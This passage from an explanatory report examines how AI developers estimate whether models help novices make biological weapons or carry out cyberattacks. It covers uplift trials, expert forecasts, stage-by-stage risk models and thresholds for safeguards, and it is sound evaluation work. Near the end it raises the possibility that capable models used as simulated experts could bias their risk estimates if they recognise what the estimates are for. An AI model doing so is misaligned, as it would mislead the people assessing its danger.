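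Walsh (2024) noted in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that RAND's trial had 15 teams, and argued that nobody should treat its findings as conclusive. If RAND split the teams evenly between the three conditions, five teams used each model. A comparison between two groups of five has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference only if the difference is at least about twice the standard deviation of the scores. RAND's result was therefore compatible with a large effect, and the models it tested are long out of date.

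By 2025 models were beating specialists on written questions. One of the hardest sets is the Virology Capabilities Test, whose questions call for practical advice on laboratory problems. Each question presents several statements, and an answer counts only if it identifies every correct one. Experts who could use any source except AI and colleagues got about 22 per cent of the questions right. In early 2025 OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94 per cent of experts on questions in their own specialities, according to METR (2026).

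Later models have kept this lead. A second version of the test has 279 questions, 107 of which require no images. On those 107, experts score 21.1 per cent and Beam, a model anyone can download, scores 52 per cent, according to Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Beam tied for third among the 13 models compared.

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) tested whether novices can use this knowledge. They gave 57 novices problems from eight sets, including the Virology Capabilities Test. The participants worked entirely on computers and had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. Ten people without a scientific background answered the written questions, alternating between using models and using only the internet. The other 47, who had scientific training and programming experience, did the coding tasks, and most of them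 completed one task under one condition.

Access to models raised accuracy from about 5 per cent to more than 17 per cent. Zhang and colleagues describe this as 4.16 times more accurate, but 4.16 is an odds ratio. The ratio of the two accuracies is about 3.5, which is the number to compare with Hong and colleagues' 1.42.

The strict marking makes differences in knowledge look larger than they are. Suppose every question has six statements and a person has the same chance of judging each one correctly. The table shows what that chance must be for the person to get the reported share of whole questions right.

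| Who answers | Whole questions right | Single statements right, if each question has six |
|---|---|---|
| Novices with only the internet | 5.1% | 61% |
| Experts without AI | 22.2% | 78% |
| Novices with models | 27.7% | 81% |
| Beam alone (second version, questions without images) | 52% | 90% |

On this assumption, novices with only the internet did slightly better than a coin toss, and models brought them to about the level of experts. That gain in knowledge is large, but easier to believe than the fivefold increase in the score. A novice who is right 81 per cent of the time would still make many mistakes in a long project.

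In one of the eight sets, models didn't help. Novices scored 53 per cent with them and 58 per cent without. Zhang and colleagues had given both groups the published paper behind the task, and they think this is why the difference disappeared. This result is less reliable than the others because something was accidentally left out of the instructions and the models sometimes refused to help. If the explanation is right, though, much of the help models give on such tasks is in finding the right source, and the measured uplift depends on how good the control group's sources are.

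### Why the results diverge

Experts write the questions for most benchmarks in technical language, and the model answers them directly. In the laboratory, a novice has to describe a problem, judge the model's reply and act on it. Something can go wrong at each step, and one mistake may spoil the work that follows.

The models in the laboratory trial often gave wrong advice. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, by Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, reports an analysis of the transcripts and notebooks by SecureBio and RAND. The analysis examined a core task that began with planning on a computer. Hong and colleagues had counted 56 of the 60 people in the model group who requested materials as having chosen correctly, but many of the 56 had requested several options and then used the wrong ones. By the new count, 29 people started the bench work with a plan that could have succeeded, and 12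 of them completed the task.

This changes the estimate of where people got stuck. About one in five of the original 56 people succeeded at the bench, which makes physical skill look like the main obstacle. Among the 29 who got past planning, 41 per cent succeeded. Planning stopped 31 people, and bench work stopped 17. Some of the 31 would probably have failed at the bench too, so 41 per cent may be too high for novices in general. Even so, part of the difficulty that people had attributed to tacit knowledge came from bad advice about a problem that required no physical skill.

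Novices also used the models less effectively than they could have. In the trial, 40 per cent of the model group never uploaded an image, although a photograph of failed work might have helped diagnose the problem. Zhang and colleagues found that the models often scored higher alone than novices did with their help. On one set of questions, novices with models got 25 per cent right, while the best model alone got 49 per cent. Researchers interviewed for *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed standard for reporting such evaluations, had seen people rely on AI too much as well as too little.

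It is not clear that using a model more would help novices do better. In the laboratory trial, people who exchanged more text with the models were not significantly more likely to complete the one task on which Hong and colleagues could test this, though the estimate was too imprecise to rule out a benefit. Volunteers who used the models also had a lower opinion of them in the eighth week than in the second, while people in the control group became more convinced that a model would have helped them.

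Physical skill also mattered, but it is hard to say how much. Both groups found YouTube more helpful than any other resource, perhaps because a video can show a technique that text can only describe. The control group could watch the same videos, so the baseline already included some of the benefit of a teacher's demonstration. But more than half of the control group completed a task that researchers had expected to be hard because people usually learn it from a mentor. This is evidence against treating all hands-on work as a strong barrier. It also complicates the dispute over tacit knowledge, since neither side had distinguished between tasks in this way.

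The gap between knowledge and bench work also affects scientists. According to Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* (*Scientific American*, September 2026), a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT found that they use AI heavily but get less help from it in the laboratory. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* (November 2026) introduced 100 tasks based on raw laboratory data, because questions built from images selected for scientific papers may miss the ambiguity of everyday work. These tasks still test what a model can interpret, without requiring a novice to act on the answer.

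### Whether the proxy is as hard as the real task

A trial on harmless tasks can inform a weapons threshold only if the tasks are similar in difficulty to the dangerous work. The laboratory trial was easier in some ways, because the volunteers didn't have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or combine the tasks into a complete project, and the organisers had simplified some of the work. It may have been harder than an attacker's situation in other ways, because the volunteers couldn't study at home or ask another person for help, and they had to stop after eight weeks.

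In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) draw on a pilot study at Los Alamos National Laboratory to set out the requirements for a good proxy task. The task must be safe even if a novice makes a mistake, and representative of what the imagined attacker would do. It should have separate segments, so that a person who fails one part can still attempt the next, and objective measurements, to prevent disputes about who succeeded. It should also be hard enough that almost nobody completes it without AI, since otherwise a model has little room to help.

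The trial's task was too easy. One of the five people with only the internet completed it at the first attempt, compared with three of the five who also had OpenAI's o1 model. A difference at least that large in the model's favour would arise by chance about one time in four. The staff also helped volunteers who were stuck, which makes the success rates harder to interpret.

The laboratory trial's core sequence, by contrast, was so hard that almost nobody completed it with or without a model, so the main measure provided little information. Recording progress on separate steps gives researchers more to compare. They could also adjust the success rate by changing the time limit or the conditions, as Romero-Severson and colleagues suggest. But if they make a proxy harder this way, it may no longer be hard for the same reasons as the real task.

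The difficulty of the proxy task also affects how large the uplift appears. Suppose a model doubles the odds of success on every task, easy or hard.

| Proxy task | Success without the model | Success with the model | Percentage points added | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 55% | 71% | 16 | 1.3 |
| Hard | 6.6% | 12.4% | 5.8 | 1.9 |
| Very hard | 0.5% | 1.0% | 0.5 | 2.0 |

If the real work is very hard and the proxy task is easy, the trial overstates the absolute uplift and understates the relative uplift. A threshold set in percentage points would then trigger safeguards too early, and one set as a ratio might trigger them too late. In the earlier examples, an easy proxy always led to early safeguards because the threshold was a fixed success rate.

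Nobody can directly check whether a proxy task is as hard as the dangerous task it stands in for, because that would require novices to attempt the dangerous task. Specialists can compare the two on paper, but they find it hard to predict how novices will do even on harmless tasks. Hong and colleagues consulted experts and ran pilot tests, yet they expected almost three times as many people in the control group to complete the core sequence as actually did. They also underestimated success on the core task that proved easiest. An expert's claim that a proxy is "about as hard" as a task no novice has been observed attempting is probably even less accurate.

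Researchers could check a proxy indirectly by giving it to people with several levels of training and comparing their progress with that of similar people in past programmes. The experts Ben Ouagrham-Gormley described at the Soviet facility needed about five years to learn weapons work. If scientists with comparable training completed a proxy in two weeks, the proxy would represent only a small part of that difficulty. Researchers could also use several different proxies. If a model helped by similar amounts on all of them, the result would depend less on how well any one of them matched the real work. Specialists with security clearance could compare the proxies with secret records.

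Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*, interviewed 16 people who had run uplift trials and found that the realism of the tasks was a common worry. (Two of Paskov's co-authors also worked on the laboratory trial.) The paper treats this as a problem of construct validity, meaning whether a study measures what it is supposed to. Running the experiment well doesn't solve the problem, because random assignment shows whether the model caused a difference between the groups (internal validity), not whether the proxy was the right task.

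They also describe threats to internal validity that are unusual in other fields. The treatment can change during a trial when a company updates its model, and people in the control group can easily use a chatbot in secret. In the laboratory trial, the model group received GPT-5 and a newer version of Claude partway through, and four people in the control group admitted using AI occasionally, although excluding them didn't change the conclusions.

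External validity is whether a result holds for other people and other times. One expert told Paskov and colleagues that studies often confuse how well people use AI now with how well they would use the same model after a few years of practice. A developer deciding whether to release a model usually needs to know how well people would use it after that practice, but an eight-week trial measures something closer to how well they use it now.

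### Newer models and longer trials

As of early November 2026, no one appears to have published a bench trial of novices using 2026 models. Rodriguez and colleagues, writing that month, still treated such trials as future work. They found that 2026 models handle badly written questions better and no longer make several of the serious mistakes that misled the volunteers. This could matter a great deal on the task they studied. If all 60 people who requested materials had started the bench work with a sound plan and 41 per cent had then succeeded, about 25 would have succeeded instead of 12.

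That is an optimistic estimate for one task, and it would not fully apply to the core sequence, where other steps also stopped people. SecureBio also has some stake in the question, since its researchers worked on the Virology Capabilities Test and the study by Zhang and colleagues. Still, planning mistakes are the difficulty that better models are most likely to remove. Better answers would be less help to a volunteer who had a correct plan but couldn't carry it out, unless models also became good at diagnosing from images what had gone wrong.

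The people with models were further ahead on nearly every step, so in a longer trial more of them might finish the tasks. But the control group would also keep learning, and if most of them eventually succeeded, the trial would show that models save time without making success much more likely. If a threshold gives the novice six months or a year, a trial of that length would be more relevant than an eight-week one, though it would cost more and lose more volunteers.

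Better training might matter as much as extra time. Before the trial, everyone received four hours of general instruction in using AI. A group that spent several weeks learning to question models, check their answers and send photographs would better represent a determined attacker. Hong and colleagues caution against using their result as an estimate of the worst case. A trial designed to estimate the worst case would be less realistic about ordinary novices, but would show what the model can do for people skilled at using it.

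Four leading models came out while the laboratory trial was running, and its results were published six months after it ended. Luca Righetti, a co-author of the trial, writes in a piece published by METR that it cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year, but that finding skilled staff is a bigger obstacle than money. Most of the cost is fixed, so testing another model in the same trial would be fairly cheap. He proposes that developers use quicker tests for each release, with trials about every six months to check whether those tests are still a good guide. He also recommends that companies prepare safeguards before a trial shows they are needed.

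His schedule works only if a company can tighten its safeguards after releasing a model and the risk in the meantime is tolerable. A company that runs a model on its own servers can tighten its safeguards later. But Reflection AI can't recall copies of Beam that people have downloaded, so a trial of a model like that would have to come before release.

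## Expert forecasts and stage-by-stage risk models

A trial can measure how often novices complete harmless laboratory tasks. A developer who wants to limit expected harm also needs to know how many people would try to make a weapon, how often they would complete every stage, and how much damage each success would do. Nobody has measured any of this for biological weapons, so researchers use expert elicitation, a structured way of collecting and combining probability estimates from specialists. Some ask specialists to estimate the risk of a catastrophe directly. Others divide a misuse route into stages, ask about each stage, and multiply the estimates.

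### A forecast for 2028

According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, its 2025 survey was the largest study so far of expert views on how language models might help people use biological weapons. The institute surveyed 46 experts in biosecurity and biology and 22 generalist forecasters with strong records in geopolitical forecasting tournaments. Fifty-nine per cent of the experts said they had expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology, and 78 per cent had a doctorate.

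Respondents estimated the probability that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028. They also estimated how that probability would change in thirteen scenarios in which AI had shown a specified ability by early 2026, and how safeguards would affect the risk. The last column of the table shows each estimate multiplied by 100,000, which is the minimum number of expected deaths it implies.

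| Scenario | Risk in 2028, median expert | Expected deaths, at least |
|---|---|---|
| No condition | 0.3% | 300 |
| A model matches a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% | 1,500 |
| AI enables half of non-experts to produce a certain virus | 1.25% | 1,250 |
| The same, with safeguards on models and screening by suppliers | 0.4% | 400 |

On these figures, the safeguards remove about nine-tenths of the risk that AI adds. But the 0.4 per cent forecast depends on more than the measures AI developers control. It also assumes that companies selling synthetic genetic material are legally required to check their customers and orders, and that the most advanced models are proprietary. Beam, which anyone can download, has since beaten the expert average on a later version of the troubleshooting test, so 0.4 per cent is probably too low for a world with such models.

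### A test score that came early

Most respondents expected no model to match the virologists until after 2030. The institute and SecureBio then tested OpenAI's o3 and found that it had matched the virologists by April 2025. Models could probably also perform well on long written questions about biological risk, another of the specified abilities. A developer that had timed its safeguards to these forecasts would have introduced them more than five years late.

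The mistake was about timing, and it doesn't directly discredit the estimate of 1.5 per cent. Conditional questions are useful because a reader can replace a bad guess about dates with a fact. Taken at face value, the experts' answers imply that the risk for 2028 was already five times their unconditional estimate when the institute published it.

The conditional estimate also has a weakness. A respondent who expected models to reach the score in the 2030s may have imagined a model that was also much better than o3 at other things, such as guiding a beginner through months of work. If models reach the score before they gain those other abilities, the score is a weaker sign of danger than the respondent assumed.

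A second survey by the institute gives some support to this explanation. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, report the views of 77 people who answered after August 2025, months after o3 had matched the virologists. The respondents' median estimate for 2028 was again 0.3 per cent, far below 1.5 per cent, even though they could have known that the condition was met. However, the panels differed, and some respondents may not have known about o3's score.

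### Forecasts of the laboratory trial

The second survey mainly tested whether forecasters could predict the results of the eight-week trial in which novices attempted harmless laboratory tasks with or without AI. The respondents were 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. They estimated what share of novices with AI and what share of novices without it would complete the core tasks.

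| | Internet only | With models |
|---|---|---|
| Median superforecaster | 8% | 16% |
| Median of all respondents | 12% | 27% |
| Median virologist | 30% | 40% |
| Result of the trial | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The superforecasters were closest to the results and the virologists furthest from them. Parry and colleagues caution that the panels were small, and none of the differences between them was statistically significant. The order also depends on the measure. The virologists' medians imply that models would raise the success rate by a third, while the superforecasters' imply that models would double it. The virologists were therefore closer on relative uplift, although they badly overestimated how many beginners would succeed.

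Respondents to the first survey underestimated how well models would do on a written test, while respondents to the second overestimated how much models would help novices with laboratory work. Adjusting the second set of forecasts upwards, on the assumption that experts always underestimate AI, would have made them less accurate.

The respondents' estimates of catastrophic risk varied widely. A quarter of them put the risk for 2028 at 0.005 per cent or less, and a quarter put it at 1 per cent or more, 200 times as high. Three months later, 65 of the 77 answered again after seeing the results of the trial and one another's forecasts. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk, 30 kept it the same and 9 raised it. The median fell from 0.3 to 0.2 per cent, and the range narrowed considerably.

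Respondents also estimated the risk if a repeat of the trial found that 25 per cent of novices succeeded with models and 5 per cent without. Their median estimate rose to 0.7 per cent, so a fivefold uplift in the laboratory roughly doubled the estimated risk. This makes sense if much of the risk has nothing to do with novices. Some could come from skilled attackers, and the survey's definition of "human-caused" also includes laboratory accidents. If novices accounted for a third of a 0.3 per cent risk, multiplying their share by five would bring the total to 0.7 per cent. Respondents gave only the total, so we can't tell whether they reasoned this way. A model with a separate estimate for each part would show the reasoning.

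### Multiplying the stages

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, set out such a model. They work at SaferAI, an organisation that studies how to manage AI risks, and they developed the method on cyberattacks, with the intention that others could apply it to biological weapons and other dangers. The basic formula is

risk = number of actors × attempts per actor per year × chance of success × harm per success.

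The chance of success is the product of the chances of completing each stage, given that the actor has completed the stages before it. If an actor can try several independent ways to complete a stage, the chance that at least one works is 1 minus the product of the chances that each fails.

If a hypothetical route has four stages, with chances of success of 0.5, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, an actor would complete the whole route on average once in 1,000 attempts.

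| | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 | Stage 4 | Whole route |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original estimate | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.001 |
| A model helps with stage 1 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0018 |
| A model helps with stage 4 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.004 |
| Stage 2 has two independent alternatives at 0.2 each | 0.5 | 0.36 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0018 |
| Every true chance is a third of the estimate | 0.17 | 0.07 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.000012 |

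Help with stage 1 adds 40 percentage points at that stage but less than doubles the total, while help with stage 4 adds only 30 points at that stage but quadruples the total. Even perfect help with stage 1 could at most double the total, because actors already complete that stage half the time. Perfect help with stage 4 could multiply it by ten. A score on a test that covers only the easy stages, however high, is therefore weak evidence of how much a model adds to the risk.

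The fourth row shows that if the modellers overlook an alternative, they would put the total at 0.001 when it is really 0.0018. The formula for alternatives assumes that the two ways fail independently. A second way helps less if both usually fail for the same reason, and it may not help at all if trying one rules out the other, which Murray and colleagues note sometimes happens.

To turn the chance of success into a threshold, a developer needs the rest of the formula and a link to test scores. Murray and colleagues make this link by showing specialists usually about five tasks of increasing difficulty from an existing test. For each task, they ask the specialists how likely an actor would be to complete a given stage with a model that could reliably do that task but nothing harder.

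Suppose 50 actors each make four attempts a year on the invented route, and each success kills 1,000 people. That gives 200 expected deaths a year without AI. Suppose also that specialists think a model scoring 60 on some test would raise the chance of success at stage 4 from 0.1 to 0.15, and one scoring 80 would raise it to 0.4. The first model would add 100 expected deaths a year and the second 600. A developer who accepts at most 400 added deaths a year would set the threshold at about 72, interpolating linearly between the two scores.

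The number of attempts may also change. If a more capable model led twice as many people to try, the expected toll with the second model would be 1,600 deaths a year instead of 800. Murray and colleagues expect that more people would try if success were more likely. They let AI affect both the number of actors and the chance of success, but they don't model the link between the two.

### How errors multiply

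In the last row of the table, specialists have overestimated the chance at each stage by a factor of three. The true total is then 81 times lower than the estimate, about 1 in 81,000. Errors in the other direction can be nearly as large. Raising the chance at stage 1 to its maximum of 1 and tripling the chance at every other stage would make the total 54 times higher.

An error of this size could mean that the threshold of 72 restricts models for no reason. If specialists had overestimated only the probabilities of stages 1 to 3, each by a factor of three, a model that made stage 4 certain would add about 67 expected deaths a year in the example, so no score would reach the developer's limit of 400.

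The errors matter less if they are independent. Suppose each of four estimates is equally likely to be three times too high or three times too low, and every stage is hard enough for both to be possible. The errors cancel completely 6 times in 16, leave the total wrong by a factor of nine 8 times in 16, and all go in the same direction 2 times in 16. But the dispute over tacit knowledge shifts several estimates in the same direction. A specialist who thinks written advice can replace hands-on training will probably be optimistic about a novice's chances at every stage that requires such training, and one who thinks it can't will probably be pessimistic at all of them.

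Some conclusions hold even when some of the estimates are far off. If a model raises the chance of success at stage 4 from 0.1 to 0.4, and that fourfold increase is right, it quadruples the overall chance of success whatever the chances at the other stages. A threshold based on relative uplift is therefore less exposed to errors about stages where the model doesn't help than one based on absolute uplift, which depends on the estimate for every stage.

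Success at one stage is also correlated with success at others, because someone who is good at one kind of laboratory work is usually good at another. Suppose one group in ten is skilled and has a 0.8 chance of passing each of two stages, while the other nine have a 0.1 chance at each. The average chance is 0.17 at each stage, and multiplying the averages gives a 0.029 chance of completing both. The true chance is 0.073, because skilled groups make up nearly half of those that pass the first stage. The estimate for the second stage should therefore be the chance among groups that passed the first, which is 0.43. An expert who gives the chance for the average group instead understates the chance of completing both stages by a factor of about 2.5.

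Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that AI capabilities also often improve together, although most current risk models treat them as independent. An AI model that doubled the chance of success at each of the four stages of the invented route would multiply the overall chance by 16. Representing these links takes a lot of work, because a risk model with five quantities has ten pairs that might be related, and one with ten quantities has 45.

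Dividing the work into more stages doesn't necessarily help. Specialists often find a narrow question easier to answer, and more stages make it easier to see where a model's help matters. But every extra stage is another estimate to get wrong, and a threefold error at each of six stages would change the result by a factor of 729. An unnecessary stage with a chance of 0.5 would halve the total for no reason. Participants in the workshop on which Jackson and colleagues based their paper doubted that the available data justified such detail, which may give a false sense of accuracy. (Malcolm Murray is one of the paper's authors, so these are partly the doubts of people who build such models.)

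### An illustrative figure for cyberattacks

Anterola and colleagues used this kind of model in July 2026 to look for minimum thresholds that all companies could share. They apply the formula to each route, add up the results, and subtract the total expected without AI. Another factor accounts for how the developer releases the AI model, since fewer people can misuse it if only approved customers have access.

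For cyberattacks, they started from an existing estimate of about $500 billion a year in worldwide costs without AI's help. They calculated that public access to a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview would add $67.9 billion a year. They compared this with a reference figure of $1 billion from California's law, although the law applies that figure to a single incident rather than a year's total. To bring the added harm below $1 billion a year, a developer would have to cut effective access to about 1.5 per cent of what public release allows.

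The $67.9 billion estimate is much less certain than it looks. The starting figure has a 90 per cent interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion, which gives results from about $14 billion to $136 billion. The calculation also leaves out how AI helps defenders. Nearly three-quarters of the added harm comes from simple, high-volume attacks such as email fraud, where Anterola and colleagues think defensive AI is most advanced. If defenders prevented all of that harm, $18.25 billion would remain.

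Anterola and colleagues chose most of the other inputs themselves, including how the harm divides between routes and how much each form of release reduces access. They present the result as an illustration and conclude from it only that public release would exceed the reference figure. That conclusion holds for every starting figure in the range, but it depends on their other assumptions.

The threshold that Anterola and colleagues propose doesn't depend on the dollar figure either. They would require stronger safeguards once a model can complete a simulated attack on a company network from start to finish within a fixed computing budget. Earlier models never completed all 32 steps, but GPT-5.5 did so in 2 of 10 attempts and Mythos Preview in 6 of 10. The risk model gives a reason to care about this ability, but Anterola and colleagues argue that the change in test results justifies the threshold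 even if the harm estimates turn out to be wrong.

The rule requires the lower end of a confidence interval for the completion rate to be above zero. With the type of interval used, one success is always enough to meet this requirement, although it was meant to prevent a single lucky attempt from deciding the matter. The rule is therefore stricter than its statistical wording suggests. A model that completes the attack 5 per cent of the time would still fail all ten of ten attempts about 60 per cent of the time, so the number of attempts largely determines when the threshold applies.

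### Why there is no figure for biology

Anterola and colleagues used the same formula for biological weapons but declined to put numbers in it. Records of cybercrime give some idea of how often people attack, how often they succeed and how much the attacks cost, so new data can correct a bad estimate. No such record exists for sophisticated biological attacks, so the estimates for each stage are specialists' beliefs about events that have never happened, and nobody can check the total against outcomes.

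Murray and colleagues note that the absence of attacks sets an upper limit on the risk. The limit is loose, however. Fifty years without a catastrophe would be compatible, at 95 per cent confidence, with an annual risk of nearly 6 per cent, so such a record could hardly distinguish a risk of 0.3 per cent from one of 1.5 per cent.

Biology also lacks a test like the simulated network attack. Anterola and colleagues found no test that covers the whole route, has been validated by others, and isn't one where the best models already score close to the maximum. Written tests cover only parts of the work. Anthropic's trials with experts come closest to covering all of it, but other researchers can't repeat them. In those trials, people with Claude Opus 4 scored 1.82 times as high as those without it. The ratio was 1.97 with Opus 4.5, just short of Anthropic's cut-off of 2, and the company then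 judged Opus 4.6 slightly less helpful. The trials were small, and without confidence intervals, readers can't tell whether the rise and fall were real or due to chance.

Expert elicitation could fill part of the gap, but the companies have no shared exercise. Anterola and colleagues want one that all the companies accept, and that covers the whole route, gives an estimate for each stage and states its baseline. RAND's trial with teams of mock attackers had a baseline, but its judges scored whole plans rather than individual stages. The best stage-by-stage study is about cyberattacks. A consortium led by FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, is working on methods for CBRN risks, and SaferAI is responsible for the risk modelling.

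Anterola and colleagues propose a biological threshold with two conditions. Simulations would have to give at least a 10 per cent chance that the model multiplies an attacker's chance of success by more than a figure fixed in advance, such as two. The model would also have to help with the bottlenecks. Otherwise, it could cross the threshold by making the easiest stages a little easier.

In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, Luca Righetti concluded that the annual chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker might rise from 0.1 to 0.6 per cent under certain conditions, mainly that AI raises by 10 percentage points the share of science undergraduates who can produce a fairly complex virus. He put the added harm at about 10,000 expected deaths a year, which implies roughly 2 million deaths per epidemic. He based the estimate on historical cases, comparisons with similar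 events and expert elicitation.

The rise is about as steep as the 2025 survey's rise from 0.3 to 1.5 per cent, but the agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. The two estimates concern different events, since Righetti counts only lone attackers. They also aren't independent, because Righetti thanks the Forecasting Research Institute for helping him run a survey.

Whether to give a number depends partly on how it will be used. Righetti's estimate lets a government compare the danger with other risks, and even a rough figure may be enough to show that safeguards are worth their cost. A minimum threshold that auditors could apply to every company needs evidence that companies can't easily dispute. Jackson and colleagues similarly think that a rough estimate, or one that is too low, may be adequate for deciding which defences to build first, while a threshold may need cautious, upper-bound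 estimates. Most existing risk models cover only some of the possible routes, so they are likely to understate the total risk.

### What structured elicitation can and cannot supply

In the Delphi method, specialists answer alone, see a summary of the group's answers and then answer again. Murray and colleagues use a variant called IDEA (investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate). Each specialist first makes a private estimate, so that nobody simply follows the most senior or confident person. The group then discusses the estimates, which can reveal that two people understood a question differently or that one of them knows a relevant case. Afterwards everyone revises their estimates in private, and the organisers combine them.

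People tend to give ranges that are too narrow, so the organisers ask each specialist for the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, a best guess, and how confident they are that the truth lies within the range. A Monte Carlo simulation then draws a value for each quantity from these ranges, calculates the risk, and repeats this many times to show how uncertain the result is. Each round uses only one specialist's answers, so if someone is pessimistic about every stage, the simulation doesn't average that pessimism away. However, the ranges describe uncertainty about the average outcome, so the method probably understates the risk where a few extreme events would cause most of the harm.

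Combining estimates reduces errors that differ from person to person. If nine specialists are each typically wrong by a factor of three, in random directions, the geometric mean of their estimates is typically wrong by a factor of only 1.4. But if all nine are three times too high because they share a mistaken belief, the mean is also three times too high, and a larger panel would make the organisers more confident in it without correcting the error.

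Discussion can correct a shared mistake only if somebody in the group has evidence against it. In one check on their method, Murray and colleagues gave a cybersecurity expert twelve probabilities to review, including three they had falsified, and he objected to all three. This suggests that a reviewer can catch bad numbers in a field with plenty of incidents to compare them with, though the check involved one expert on one occasion. A biologist reviewing the chance that a novice completes some stage of weapons work would have far less evidence to compare it with. Jackson and colleagues conclude that specialists struggle to give informed judgements without data to calibrate them. They also think reliance on elicitation is growing partly to make up for tests that don't measure what risk models need.

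The specialists needed, who understand both the weapons field and what AI can do, are also scarce, and a single risk model can take up to a month of part-time work from each of them. In SaferAI's companion study of cyberattacks, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), nine experts took part in the Delphi exercise, which covered only one of the nine scenarios, according to Anterola and colleagues. For the other eight, the researchers used language models to simulate experts, and one human expert checked the results for implausible values.

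Simulated experts are cheap and fairly consistent. In one comparison, their estimates of uplift from two similar tests differed by no more than 3.6 percentage points. But they may still be inaccurate, and their estimates matched those of only one of two groups of human experts. Jackson and colleagues also warn that the method is circular, since the system estimating the danger is the same kind of system as the one being assessed. More capable models might bias their answers if they recognise what the estimates are for.

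A better check is to have specialists predict something that researchers are about to measure, as the Forecasting Research Institute did with the laboratory trial. Parry and colleagues identified the 15 respondents who had predicted the trial's results best, none of whom was a virologist. Their median estimate of the risk for 2028 fell from 0.18 per cent to 0.10 per cent, half the whole panel's figure, after they saw the results. An organiser could give such people's forecasts more weight, but predicting how novices do in an eight-week trial is a different skill from predicting whether an epidemic will happen. The check works best for individual stages where researchers can test a harmless task in place of the real one. Organisers can't use it to estimate how many people would attempt an attack.

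## Choosing a threshold when the difficulty is uncertain

Each method of estimating the difficulty of weapons work, or how much a model helps with it, is likely to have its own kind of error.

| Case | Estimate | Evidence | Likely error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nth Country Experiment, 1964–67 | Whether a small team can design a nuclear weapon from public sources | One team of physicists | Makes a weapon look too easy, because the team was unusually able and needed no materials |
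| Past chemical and biological programmes | How often groups and states succeed | A few programmes, most of them badly run | Makes the work look too hard for a well-run group |
| National Academies ranking, 2018 | Which capabilities deserve most concern | A panel's judgement on four factors | Makes the work look too hard as technology improves |
| Karnofsky's rule, 2024 | Which catastrophic weapon is among the easiest for an advised novice | Talks with specialists and rough damage estimates | Sets the threshold too high if specialists miss an easier route |
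| Anthropic's planning trial, 2025 | How much a model improves a novice's plan | Groups of 8 to 10 people, two days | Overstates the help if hands-on skill is the main barrier, understates it if attackers learn over months |
| Laboratory trial, 2025 | How much models help novices at the bench | 153 novices, eight weeks, harmless tasks | Probably understates the help from newer models and to practised users |
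| Forecasting surveys, 2025 | When models will reach certain abilities, and how much they help | Specialists and generalist forecasters | Expected high test scores too late, but too much help in the laboratory |
| OpenAI's adjusted test scores, 2026 | How much a model knows | Written tests, counting refusals as correct | Overstates knowledge |
| Stage-by-stage risk models | The chance of completing a whole route | Specialists' estimates, multiplied | Can be far off either way, and too low if modellers miss an alternative |

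A developer can't average these errors away, because the estimates concern different things. Some of the errors also grow as tools and models improve, so a ranking from 2018 and a trial of 2025 models both understate the current danger.

The cases also differ in how they turn an estimate into a decision. Livermore's experiment didn't lead to a threshold, and the National Academies panel produced only an order of priority. Karnofsky would act once a model passes the hardest practical test, and Anterola and colleagues would act on a 10 per cent chance of a set amount of uplift, if the model also helps with the bottlenecks. Anthropic and OpenAI have applied safeguards when they couldn't rule a capability out, but they haven't said how much doubt is enough to require safeguards.

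### How much doubt is enough

Suppose adding safeguards causes a loss of *C*, and leaving a model unguarded when it is above the threshold causes a loss of *L*. If the chance that the model is above the threshold is *p*, the expected loss from leaving it unguarded is *pL*. Safeguards are worth adding when *pL* is greater than *C*, or equivalently when *p* is greater than *C*/*L*. With *C* = 1 and *L* = 50, they are worth adding once *p* exceeds 2 per cent. A developer who waited until the model was more likely than not to be above the threshold would accept an expected loss of up to 25 to avoid a loss of 1.

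A rule-out therefore has to show much more than that a model is probably safe. Suppose a model has a 20 per cent chance of being above the threshold before testing. It then fails a test that 90 per cent of models above the threshold would pass and 90 per cent of models below it would fail. The chance that it is above the threshold drops to 2.7 per cent, which is still too high. Failing a second, equally good test would lower the chance to 0.3 per cent, but only if the two tests were independent. If the evaluators elicited poor performance both times for the same reason, the second failure would add little evidence.

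The rule assumes that safeguards work perfectly. If they prevent only a share *e* of the loss, they are worth using when *p* is greater than *C*/(*eL*). This threshold is 4 per cent for safeguards that prevent half the loss and 20 per cent for those that prevent a tenth.

A bigger problem is that *L* is hard to estimate, because it depends on the same uncertain quantities as a stage-by-stage risk model. If *L* could be anything from 5 to 500, the probability of danger that justifies safeguards could be anything from 20 to 0.2 per cent. The rule can't determine *L*, but a developer's choice of threshold implies a value for it. A developer who adds safeguards only when the probability reaches 10 per cent is assuming that a dangerous model without safeguards would do about ten times as much harm as the safeguards would.

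*L* also depends on how fast a developer can correct a mistake. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) lists whether a deployment can be reversed among the considerations that affect when to test. A company that hosts its own model can add safeguards later, so the loss is limited to what happens before then. Most of *L* would fall on the public, while much of *C* falls on the company and its customers, so a company that counted only its own costs would leave too many models without safeguards.

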